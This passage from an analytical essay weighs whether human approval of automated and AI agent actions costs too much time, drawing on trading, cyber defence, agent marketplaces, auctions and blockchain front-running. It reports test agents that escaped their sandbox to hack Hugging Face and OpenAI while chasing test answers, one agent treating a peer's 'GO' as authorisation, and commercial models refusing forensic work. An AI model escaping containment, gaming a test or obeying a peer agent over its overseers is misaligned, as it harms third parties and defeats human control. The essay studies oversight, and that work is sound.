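| Automatic shutdown | A loss limit for some strategies of one trading group | It didn't cover the order software |

Knight's $2 million position limit could have prevented nearly all of the damage, but exceeding it had no effect. Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a working limit, which a person had chosen beforehand, would have stopped the system almost immediately, faster than anyone could have reacted.

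The emails gave people much more time to act. If the first email had paged an engineer at 8:01, the engineer would typically have responded and diagnosed the problem about an hour before the market opened. An agent's request for approval can fail in the same way if it arrives among messages that people have learned to ignore.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but the system kept trading while Knight's technical team looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, the team made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The SEC concluded that the technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. As a holding action, disconnecting would have delayed some customers' orders but let the team look for the fault without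 losing $10 million a minute. If they had disconnected after five minutes, the loss might have been nearer $50 million.

Knight's own software caused its losses without any rival having to plan them, so the case is only weak evidence about time exploitation. But it shows how much a fast system can lose when warnings don't reach a person who knows how to stop it and is allowed to. A firm that removes an approval step because it is too slow still needs that person. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in a case the SEC described as its first under the market access rule.

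### Trading by AI agents

Most automated trading has followed rules or statistical models that people designed for a particular task. Agents built on language models can plan a series of steps and choose their own methods, which makes it harder to set limits covering everything they might do. They don't seem to be trading on their own much yet. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She draws on *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by FMSB, an industry body that sets standards for wholesale markets. According to The Full FX's *AI in Markets*, the review found that AI dealing with the market doesn't currently operate autonomously but runs inside existing trading systems, under human supervision and firms' existing controls on algorithms.

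Breeden warns that this could change quickly. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan planned to introduce agents in 2026 that could run by themselves for hours, although the bank's chief analytics officer said that longer-running agents weren't yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

Language models are far too slow to compete in races lasting millionths of a second. They are better suited to deciding what to hold, when to change a strategy or how to sell a large position over an afternoon. Unless the market is moving fast, many of these decisions can wait a few minutes, so human approval is more practical for them than for individual orders.

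Regulators have largely stopped aiming for human approval of every action. Breeden considers it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, and says that more sophisticated governance and accountability may be needed. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports similar warnings about generative AI from executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The executives regard checks on individual outputs as inadequate and want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process. Industry participants also told the Bank that their usual methods of validation and control were under strain as agents moved into core processes, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down*.

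Regulators still want people to approve some actions. In June 2026 the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed that firms match human oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. The FSB's final report in October called for clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The practices are not binding. The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, similarly says that firms using AI in trading must set boundaries and be able to intervene when a system behaves unexpectedly, according to GRC Report's *AFM Urges Strong Human Oversight*.

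A trading firm could apply this by letting an agent buy and sell freely until its losses reach a set limit, and requiring approval before it raises that limit or enters a new market. People would then review only a few large decisions, which can usually wait. The firm would need to choose the triggers carefully, because an agent that has to ask before selling whenever prices fall by 3% will be waiting for an answer when delay costs the most, as will every other agent with the same rule.

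Approval within each firm also does little to prevent herding, where many agents react to the same event in the same way and make a fall in prices worse. A reviewer at one firm may approve a sale that looks sensible while reviewers at fifty other firms do the same. Waiting for these approvals might help the market by slowing the fall and giving people time to think. But each firm would get a better price by selling before the others, so it would have a reason to drop its own approval step.

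Central banks are studying this risk through simulation. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is working with foreign counterparts to understand how AI agents might affect trading, and that the tests focus on herding during market stress. In June Breeden described experiments with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. She said the work could also consider whether markets need new safeguards, such as a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

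## Do attackers win because defenders wait for approval?

Human approval is harder to justify in cyber defence than in share trading, because getting approval takes about as long as an intruder may need to reach another computer. Security companies often cite the speed of attacks to argue that machines should respond by themselves. But we can't blame approval for a defender's loss without knowing what the defender was doing while the intruder moved.

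### How fast do intruders move?

The usual measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, the time it takes to move from the first compromised computer to another. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), criminals took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. They were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. CrowdStrike sells security software, so it has an interest in the result, and outsiders can't easily check its own data.

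Suppose an agent notices the intruder at once, and breakout times follow the model above, with an average of 29 minutes. An approval that takes 20 minutes then arrives before the intruder has moved on in about half of cases. If the engineer relies on an AI summary and answers in 10 to 12 minutes, the share rises to about two-thirds. Neither approval would arrive in time against an intruder who needs 27 seconds. By this calculation, waiting for a person could decide the outcome of a large share of intrusions.

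The breakout figures don't show that attackers win because defenders wait for approval. The average breakout time leaves out intruders who were stopped on the first computer, so it can't show how often defenders win. It also doesn't show whether anyone had noticed the intruder before the breakout. Approval can cause a delay only after a person or program has noticed the problem and proposed a response.

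CrowdStrike also reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. Many intruders log in with stolen credentials, as in the example of the payment server, which makes them harder for an agent to tell from employees. A human check is therefore more useful in these cases, although there is less and less time for one.

### Fast hand-offs and slow detection

Another widely quoted figure is the time between one criminal group breaking in and handing the access to a second group, which does the damage, for example by locking the victim's files and demanding a ransom. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual review by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

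The hand-off is 1,300 times faster because the first group now often installs the second group's preferred tools during the break-in, so the second can start as soon as it connects, not because anyone works that much faster. A defender who took twenty minutes to approve isolating the computer would miss the hand-off but might still prevent the damage that the second group had planned. Such hand-offs are also a minority of cases. Prior compromise, the category that covers them, was the way in for 10% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 and 30% of those involving ransomware.

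Meanwhile, the median time before anyone detected an intruder rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122 days. Fourteen days is about a thousand times as long as the engineer's approval delay. In nearly half of Mandiant's cases, someone other than the victim found the first evidence. Companies tend to call Mandiant after an intrusion has succeeded, so its cases probably overstate how slow detection usually is. But waiting for approval can't explain much of the two weeks for these victims, because they had nothing to approve until someone detected the intruder.

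The two sets of figures are compatible, because an intruder can reach a second computer within half an hour and then stay on the network for two weeks. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent, because they may be the only warning before the second group arrives. This advice is about noticing and escalating, and a company could follow it without changing who approves the response.

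### Attackers' own approval steps

Some attackers still wait for a person's approval even though they have handed most of the work to AI. They would have a strong reason to stop if waiting were always a serious handicap.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its AI model Claude for espionage. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: moving from reconnaissance to attack, using stolen credentials to go further, and deciding what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

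Human review therefore took about a twentieth as long as the AI's work, not counting any time Claude spent waiting for someone to become available. The spies had much the same reason as defenders to consult a human, since Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Waiting also did them little harm, because a victim who hasn't noticed an intruder isn't rushing to stop the attack.

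By November 2026, at least one group had dropped human approval altogether. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers' system turned newly published security fixes into attacks with no human at any stage. Data on its server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. How much the system achieved is less clear. A Google analyst says in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that the attackers used it to gain unauthorised access to organisations. In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously describes a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in".

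The model in the second section suggests why the two groups made different choices. A criminal with thousands of possible targets loses almost nothing when one attempt fails, so L is small and asking isn't worth the delay. A spy who blunders may alert a government to the whole operation, so L is much larger. Automated tools that act without asking gain speed but lose stealth, as Otto notes, and they leave obvious traces for defenders to notice even when they succeed.

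The approval that matters most against this kind of attack may be the one to install an update. Costello points out that a security fix is public as soon as its maker releases it but protects only those who have installed it. A company that takes a week to test and approve each update gives attackers that week to study the fix. But faster approval would help only where a fix exists. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 exploitation began, on average, seven days before the fix was released. Google counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew about them, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025.

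### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented attack at machine speed started by accident in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find answers to the test there. About 700 agents took part, according to Breached.company (2026), and no person was directing them. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

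The agents spent the first two days mostly on preparations outside Hugging Face. The table lists their main steps inside it, using times from OpenAI and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). A cluster is a group of servers that run as one system.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the agents' first command |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | The agents obtain secret data from a server | 11 hours 29 minutes before |
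| 16:07 | They run their first command on a server | 0 |
| By 19:53 | They have full control of one machine | 3 hours 46 minutes |
| 22:43 | They gain administrator access to several clusters | 6 hours 36 minutes |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action, after the security team has cut network access | 46 hours 7 minutes |

On the Saturday the agents took 7,677 actions, or one about every eleven seconds. Most of the actions in the campaign failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*), but the agents could keep trying until something worked. No engineer could have reviewed a separate response to each action, but containing the intrusion depended mainly on one decision, to cut off the agents' access. Nearly four hours passed between the first command and full control of a machine, which was enough time for eleven twenty-minute approvals.

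### Where the time went

Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a language model sorting its security alerts helped to flag the compromise. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, explains that the company's automated detection system combined the signals correctly but didn't raise the alert's severity or page the staff on call. Breached.company also describes a failure to escalate. noze places the fault slightly earlier and says that the system never combined the signals.

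In all of these accounts, the delay came before anyone could have asked for approval, and none of them mentions a responder waiting for permission. If someone did need twenty minutes to approve cutting the connection, that would be less than 1% of the 46 hours. Hugging Face's remedy also addressed this earlier delay. The intrusion had run over a weekend, so the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

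AI helped more once people were involved. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. But the commercial models it tried first refused much of the work, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The investigators lost some time to these safeguards, though not to waiting for human approval. The company switched to an open model on its own computers, and it advises others to have one ready before an incident.

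The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test. But to clean up, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, partly because staff couldn't always tell harmless leftover test code from hidden malicious software.

OpenAI's own timeline gives more precise times for the human response and lists more missed chances. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't understand why those messages mattered. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the same series of tests, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The alert had reached people two weeks before the break-in at Hugging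 Face, and they made the wrong decision. In the model's terms, the reviewer rejected a correct action, so a faster answer would not have changed the outcome.

The agents overloaded an internal server on 5 July, and OpenAI took it offline the same day and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet just after midnight. OpenAI had a monitoring method that reads models' written reasoning, but wasn't using it on these tests. Breached.company reports that OpenAI later estimated this method would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents touched Hugging Face. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also emphasises warning signs that staff missed and gaps in monitoring.

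The clearest candidate for a delay caused by waiting for approval came later, on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine and created an administrator account. The first of these happened at 14:43, so a decision within twenty minutes of the alert would have been early enough to prevent all three.

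Investigation took up some of the five and a half hours, because at first nothing linked the alert to Hugging Face. Uncertainty about who could stop the tests may have added to the delay. OpenAI's planned improvements include clearer rules on who decides to pause or end a run and which warning signs require escalation. That would be a problem of unclear authority rather than slow approval, and a company can fix it by naming the person on call who may stop a test without consulting anybody else.

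The case also supports keeping approval, because the attacking agents were working without it. OpenAI had left out of these tests a feature it offers customers called auto-review, in which a second model checks actions that need special permissions and then blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary trials afterwards, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. The agents took an action every eleven seconds, so a person could hardly have answered all the resulting questions, but blocking each flagged action until someone answered would have kept the agents inside the test.

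The agents sometimes waited for each other. At 03:06 on 13 July they had a working attack on an OpenAI server, but they held it until other agents gave a signal and used it at 08:46. According to Breached.company, another agent recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was wrong but joined in when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although the sender had no authority to give it.

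### Were attacks always this fast?

Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, thinks the whole argument about speed is misleading. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that attackers automated their work decades ago. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, infected a tenth of the internet in under a day. In 2003 the Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.

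At that rate, Slammer could double 28 times in about four minutes, the median time that small companies in incident.io's data took to post a first message after an alert. That would multiply infections by more than 250 million, if there were enough machines left to infect. Human approval was too slow to stop it. But the worm couldn't infect a computer without the flaw, however fast it spread, and owners could have fixed the flaw weeks earlier without rushing. Hutchins concludes that proactive defence works better than fast reaction and that even the fastest attacks can be stopped without AI.

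Hutchins also considers language models slow by the standards of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". He believes that most criminals haven't adopted generative AI because they can buy ready-made services that work well enough, and that news coverage exaggerates how common AI attacks are. Ransomware reported as the first powered by AI turned out to be a university research project. Kutscher's account of 2025 supports this view, because Mandiant still traced the great majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures. Both judgements predate Google's findings of November 2026. One fully automated operation doesn't show that most criminals work this way, but Google expects attackers to keep using such tools.

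*Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that AI agents greatly increase the number of routes an attacker can try, how quickly it can replace a failed one, and how much evidence defenders must interpret. A worm like Slammer repeats one method, so fixing one flaw stops it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried something else when its controls blocked them. These agents were far slower than Slammer, but a defender had to close many more gaps to stop them.

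Much of the evidence still supports Hutchins on prevention. Hatagale notes that the weaknesses at Hugging Face were mostly ordinary, such as a single credential that worked across several clusters. Strict permissions and network limits worked where the company had set them beforehand. The agents tried to reach the company's main production database and failed because the network rules didn't allow the connection. A person had decided on those rules in advance, so nobody had to be awake to block the attempt.

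Prevention also has limits. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about, and no one can patch an unknown flaw, so somebody or something has to react when an attacker finds one first. Planting fake credentials across a network is an inexpensive way to make reacting easier, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, suggests it, according to Red Sky Alliance. No employee has a reason to use these credentials, so an alert triggered by one is much more reliable than most alerts.

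In the earlier worked example, an agent that was right 95% of the time did better to ask a human if the answer came within 7.5 minutes. If an alert from a decoy credential raises its accuracy to 99%, that limit drops to about one minute. The agent should then act on such alerts at once and ask only about doubtful ones, unless intruders learn to trigger the decoys on purpose.

### A fast defence that failed

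Acting quickly can also harm defenders. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers, crashing those that loaded it. CrowdStrike sent updates of this type to all customers at once because they help the software recognise new methods of attack, which change quickly. It withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate it had already affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment. Many of the computers could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand, which took days in some organisations.

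CrowdStrike's faulty update shows how large L can be when a defensive system acts everywhere at once, although people had prepared the update, so this wasn't an AI agent acting without permission, and no attacker caused the crashes. The engineer who wrongly isolates one payment server can reconnect it a few minutes later. CrowdStrike also reversed its mistake fairly quickly, but the crashed computers couldn't receive the correction.

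Human approval might not have prevented the outage. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker let the file through, and a person reading it under time pressure would probably have approved it too. Loading the file on a few hundred computers first would have exposed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. Customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against a new method of attack, and some intruders will be fast enough to exploit the delay, but a faulty update will now crash far fewer computers before someone stops it.

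## Do slow bidders and sellers lose to fast automated ones?

How much a slow seller loses depends on whether buyers wait for its offer. In some markets buyers don't wait, and in others the rules or a limit set in advance make up for most of the delay.

### A market where agents take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents do all the buying and selling. Each customer's agent receives a request, such as one for a restaurant that serves a certain dish and has outdoor seating. It searches a catalogue and messages the businesses' agents to ask about prices and amenities. A business's agent can reply with a formal proposal listing items and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying for it, and can do so as soon as the first one arrives.

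The researchers recorded how often agents chose the first, second or third proposal they received, both for Mexican restaurants and for building contractors. Microsoft's own account of *Magentic Marketplace* gives these shares:

| Customer's model | First proposal | Second | Third | First divided by third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13 |
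| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% | – |

The paper's widely quoted "10-30x" advantage comes from the ratios in the last column, though the lowest ratio the paper reports is 4.5, for GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor. These ratios are unstable when few agents choose the third proposal. Every share in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each model may have made only about fifteen purchases. In that case, one purchase going the other way would cut a ratio from 14 to 6.5.

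Bansal and colleagues call this an advantage for speed over quality, but they don't say that the later proposals in this test were any better. If all three were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. Some indirect evidence suggests that taking the first proposal does hurt customers. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the value customers got from their purchases fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that agents with more options were more likely to receive a poor proposal early and accept it.

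A seller that replies late loses orders even when all the offers are equal. Suppose three equally good restaurants reply in random order, so each gets a third of the orders. One owner then starts approving every quote, which takes four minutes, so that restaurant's proposal always arrives last. If customers' agents choose the third proposal 6.7% of the time, the restaurant loses four-fifths of its orders. The loss could be even larger, because the proposals in the experiment probably arrived much less than four minutes apart.

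The owner can avoid most of this loss by approving a price list in advance instead of approving each quote. The agent can then quote listed prices immediately and ask the owner only about exceptions, such as a discount for a party of forty. A fixed price list may also help the agent bargain, for the reasons Schelling gave, but only with customers who particularly want this restaurant.

The slow restaurant loses an opportunity, since its competitors would have answered just as quickly even if nobody had been waiting for an owner. Approval on the buyer's side could improve the result. If the customer's agent has to show its choice to the customer before paying, more proposals can arrive in the meantime for the customer to compare.

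### Do newer models still do this?

The models in that experiment date from 2025 or earlier. None of the 2026 studies below repeats its test of proposals arriving one after another, but together they suggest when the bias is likely to persist.

Most models can compare offers shown side by side. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between pairs of hotels, with each pair shown in both orders. Twenty-three responded to differences between the hotels. The other five, all small, picked whichever came first 88% to 100% of the time. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 shopping sessions by AI agents with data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low position in the list did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected.

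Order matters more when a model gathers the information itself. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, questions about fictional people and events. The search tool returned the same documents in two orders. Putting a misleading document ahead of the correct one increased the share of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with clear results. When the models received all the evidence at once, its order had a detectable effect on only one.

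Stopping too early explains some of these errors. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 43% of the trials where it didn't open the correct document, and in none of the 58 where it did. MiniMax M2.5 was wrong in 66% of trials even after opening the correct document. A misleading document is different from a competitor's quote, but a newer shopping agent might well make the same mistake if it can pay before seeing every offer.

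A market's rules can remove the advantage of speed or make it decisive. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a test market where sellers submit sealed offers and each customer compares them all at once, so replying early gains nothing. GPT-5.4 did much better there when it reasoned for longer, winning 76% of sales and earning $1,936 at high reasoning effort, compared with 36% and $266 at none.

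De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues gave language models 90 seconds to respond in a simulated freight market (*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, 2026). One large model, DeepSeek-R1, ran so slowly on their single workstation that it kept missing the limit, and it secured a trading partner only 2.5% of the time. An agent that had to consult a person would usually miss a limit like that too.

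Acting quickly can also lead to mistakes. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market and gave some agents sales targets and deadlines. Agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921, but all five models tested also tried more often to promise one item to several buyers. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods belonging to 69 employees, whose agents closed 186 deals without asking them. The software chose at random which agent acted next, so a fast reply gave no advantage. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned, which a single question would have prevented. Anthropic doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

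### Bidding in the last seconds

People faced a similar problem in online auctions long before AI agents. An eBay auction ends at a fixed time, and the winner pays slightly more than the second-highest bid. Many bidders wait until the last few seconds, a tactic called sniping.

Suppose Ann would pay up to $100 for a camera, but bids only $60 and plans to raise her bid if someone beats it. With five seconds left, a rival who would pay up to $80 bids that amount and wins at about $61, because the auction ends before Ann can raise her bid. This is time exploitation, since the rival waited until Ann could no longer respond. Bidding this late, known as sniping, is risky for the rival because the bid may not register in time.

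Amazon used to run auctions with a different rule. They ended only once ten minutes had passed without a bid, so a last-second bid would have given Ann at least ten minutes to respond. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared the two sites:

| Auctions that received a bid | eBay | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| In the last hour before the scheduled end | More than two-thirds | Less than a quarter |
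| In the last ten minutes | More than half | 11% |

More than a tenth of the eBay auctions received a bid in the last ten seconds. Roth and Ockenfels also found that experienced bidders were more likely than beginners to bid late on eBay and less likely to do so on Amazon, which suggests that people learned when sniping worked. The two sites differed in other ways, such as what people sold there. But *An Experimental Analysis of Ending Rules in Internet Auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) found in controlled experiments that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference in late bidding.

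A ten-minute extension would usually be long enough for a person who responds to an alert in four or five minutes. It would be too short for the twenty-minute approval in the server example, unless other people's bids kept extending the auction.

### What a maximum bid can and can't do

Ann doesn't need to be present when the auction ends. Both sites let bidders enter a maximum, and the site then bids for them, raising their offer only as much as needed to stay ahead. If Ann enters $100 on the first day, the rival's last-second bid of $80 only raises the price to about $81, and she wins the camera while she is asleep. A rival who bids $120 will beat her, but she didn't want to pay more than $100 anyway.

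A maximum bid authorises bidding in advance, so a sniper has no approval delay to exploit at the end of the auction. An AI agent could use the same method in any auction where its owner knows what the item is worth to them.

A maximum bid set in advance works less well when the owner's valuation changes during the auction. Suppose Ann thinks an antique clock is worth $100, and then two dealers bid it up to $300. They may know that it is rare, and Ann might offer more if she were watching, but her maximum stays the same. It can also make her overpay if she learns, too late to stop the bidding, that the clock is a copy.

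Experts therefore have an extra reason to bid late, since an early bid shows others that the item is valuable. Roth and Ockenfels found more late bidding for antiques than for computers, which fits this explanation because computers are easier to value. An agent could follow a more detailed instruction, such as "go up to $250 if a known dealer bids more than $100". But its owner would have to think of the conditions beforehand, and a rival who knew the rule could place such a bid just to make the owner pay more.

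### Advertising auctions

When someone opens a web page, the site may auction its advertising slots while the page loads. An exchange sends a description of each slot and its likely viewer to advertisers' bidding systems, which typically have about a tenth of a second to reply.

As in share trading, people make their choices beforehand. Advertisers set a budget, a target audience, a maximum bid and a limit on how quickly the software may spend the money. Suppose a shop makes one sale per thousand views and earns £2 from each sale. Each view is then worth 0.2 pence, so the shop might set that as its maximum bid and allow £500 a day. The software can then buy 250,000 or more views a day without asking anyone. If the shop has overestimated its sales, it can lose no more than £500 a day, and someone can correct the estimate the next morning.

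The budget can also cause a delay. If it runs out at three in the afternoon and only the marketing manager can raise it, the shop stops bidding until the manager responds, and its rivals face one fewer competitor. Where advertisers pay per click, a rival could cause this deliberately by clicking on the shop's advertisements all morning. Spreading the budget evenly over the day limits the damage, though the shop may then miss some good opportunities early on.

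### Sellers who change prices at different speeds

Slowness doesn't always hurt a seller whose price stays on display. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large American online retailers. Two could change their prices hourly, one daily, and two weekly. The faster retailers charged less for the same products and reacted when slower rivals changed their prices.

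A small example shows how this can raise the slower seller's profit. Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them nothing to supply. Each shop's weekly sales are

120 − 10 × (its own price) + 8 × (the other shop's price).

A shop earns the most by charging 6 + 0.4P, where P is its competitor's price. If both shops set their prices at the same time, each ends up charging $10, selling 100 units and earning $1,000.

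Now suppose Shop A changes its price once a week and Shop B once an hour. A knows that B will respond to whatever price it chooses. Cutting its price would win few customers, because B would soon cut its own. Raising it costs A less than before, because B will raise its price too, though by a smaller amount. A's best choice takes this response into account:

| | Shop A's price and profit | Shop B's price and profit |
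|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | $10.00, $1,000 | $10.00, $1,000 |
| A sets its price weekly, B hourly | $12.35, $1,038 | $10.94, $1,197 |

Both shops earn more than they would at equal speed, and B gains more than its rival, but their customers pay higher prices. Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by about 5% in the market they studied, compared with retailers setting prices simultaneously. That estimate depends on their model of competition, since nobody observed the same retailers at equal speeds.

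A shop whose manager approves every price change is in much the same position as Shop A. In this example, dropping the approval step to match B's speed would reduce A's profit from $1,038 to $1,000. A would benefit from more speed only if it became faster than B.

The result depends on some customers preferring A even at a higher price. If the products were identical and everyone bought the cheapest, B could undercut A by a cent and take all its sales until A's next price change. A slow seller can also lose money when its costs rise suddenly and it keeps selling at the old price. Market makers have the same problem with stale quotes, although a shop usually has hours to react.

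### Trades that rivals can see before they settle

The clearest case of rivals exploiting a visible pause comes from blockchains, which are public records of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a new transaction usually waits several seconds or longer in a queue that anyone can read, until a participant adds it to a batch. The participants who assemble batches can choose the order of the transactions, and have generally put those with higher fees first.

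*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented automated traders that watched this queue for profitable trades. When one found an opportunity, it submitted its own transaction with a higher fee to get ahead. Several traders often pursued the same opportunity, repeatedly outbidding each other's fees within seconds. The paper also warned that those who order the transactions could take these profits for themselves, which might give them reasons to rewrite the blockchain's recent history.

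Suppose Ann wants to spend $10,000 on a digital coin through an automated exchange. The exchange holds 100 coins and $100,000, and it sets prices so that the number of coins multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. Ignoring fees, the attack goes like this:

1. Ann submits her order, which would get her 9.09 coins if it went through immediately.
2. An automated trader sees the order in the queue and pays a higher fee to go first. It spends $5,000 on 4.76 coins, which pushes up the price.
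3. Ann's order goes through at the higher price and gets her only 8.28 coins. Her purchase pushes the price up further.
4. The trader sells its 4.76 coins for about $5,970 and makes a profit of $970.

Ann can protect herself by stating the fewest coins she will accept, much like a maximum bid in an auction. If she had insisted on at least nine, the trader could have made only about $110 from her order. But with a strict limit, her order fails if the price rises slightly for ordinary reasons, and she then has to try again, possibly at a worse price.

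All three conditions for time exploitation hold here. The trader can see the order waiting, it can profit by acting first, and Ann can't reverse the trade afterwards. The pause comes from the network, so removing human approval would not shorten it. If Ann's agent asked her privately before submitting the order, traders watching the queue would learn nothing from the request.

But human approval can also take place in public. Some shared accounts need several people to sign a transaction, and in some designs the first person records the proposal on the blockchain for the others to approve. Anyone can then see the proposed purchase, possibly for hours, while the other signers decide.

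## Can a rival attack the approval step itself?

Traders who watch Ethereum's queue exploit a pause that would exist anyway. A rival can also make approval slower or less careful by attacking when reviewers are away, overloading them with requests, or convincing someone there is no time to ask for approval. Criminals already attack at night and fake emergencies. The evidence on overloaded reviewers comes mostly from experiments and simulations.

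### Do attackers choose their hours?

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases that the security company's teams handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside the victim's working hours, which Sophos counts as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday. But those hours make up only 50 of the week's 168, so attacks at random times would fall outside them 70% of the time.

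| Event | Observed share | Share expected by chance | Attacks per hour, compared with the rest of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware launched off-hours | 88% | 70% | 3.1 times as many |
| Data stolen off-hours | 79% | 70% | 1.6 times as many |
| Attack started between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. | 37% | 17% | 2.9 times as many |

The last row covers 321 cases since January 2023 for which Sophos could establish a starting time.

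The result for data theft is the least certain. MEA Tech Watch's copy of the press release, *Sophos Active Adversary Report 2026* (2026), gives the off-hours share as 65%, which would be less than expected by chance. The full report gives 78.85%, and Sophos repeats that figure elsewhere on its website. The result also depends on how working hours are defined. If the working day ran from nine to five, the baseline would be 76%, and 79% would hardly stand out. The ransomware figure is well above either baseline.

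Attackers usually have time to choose when to strike. Half of the intruders in Sophos's cases had been inside for three days or more before anyone detected them. But attackers working office hours in a distant time zone could produce a similar pattern of night-time launches, since 11 p.m. in New York is early morning in Moscow. Launching ransomware at night also makes employees less likely to notice files becoming unreadable and raise the alarm. The figures are therefore consistent with attackers exploiting the time of day, but they don't show that anyone was targeting the approval step.

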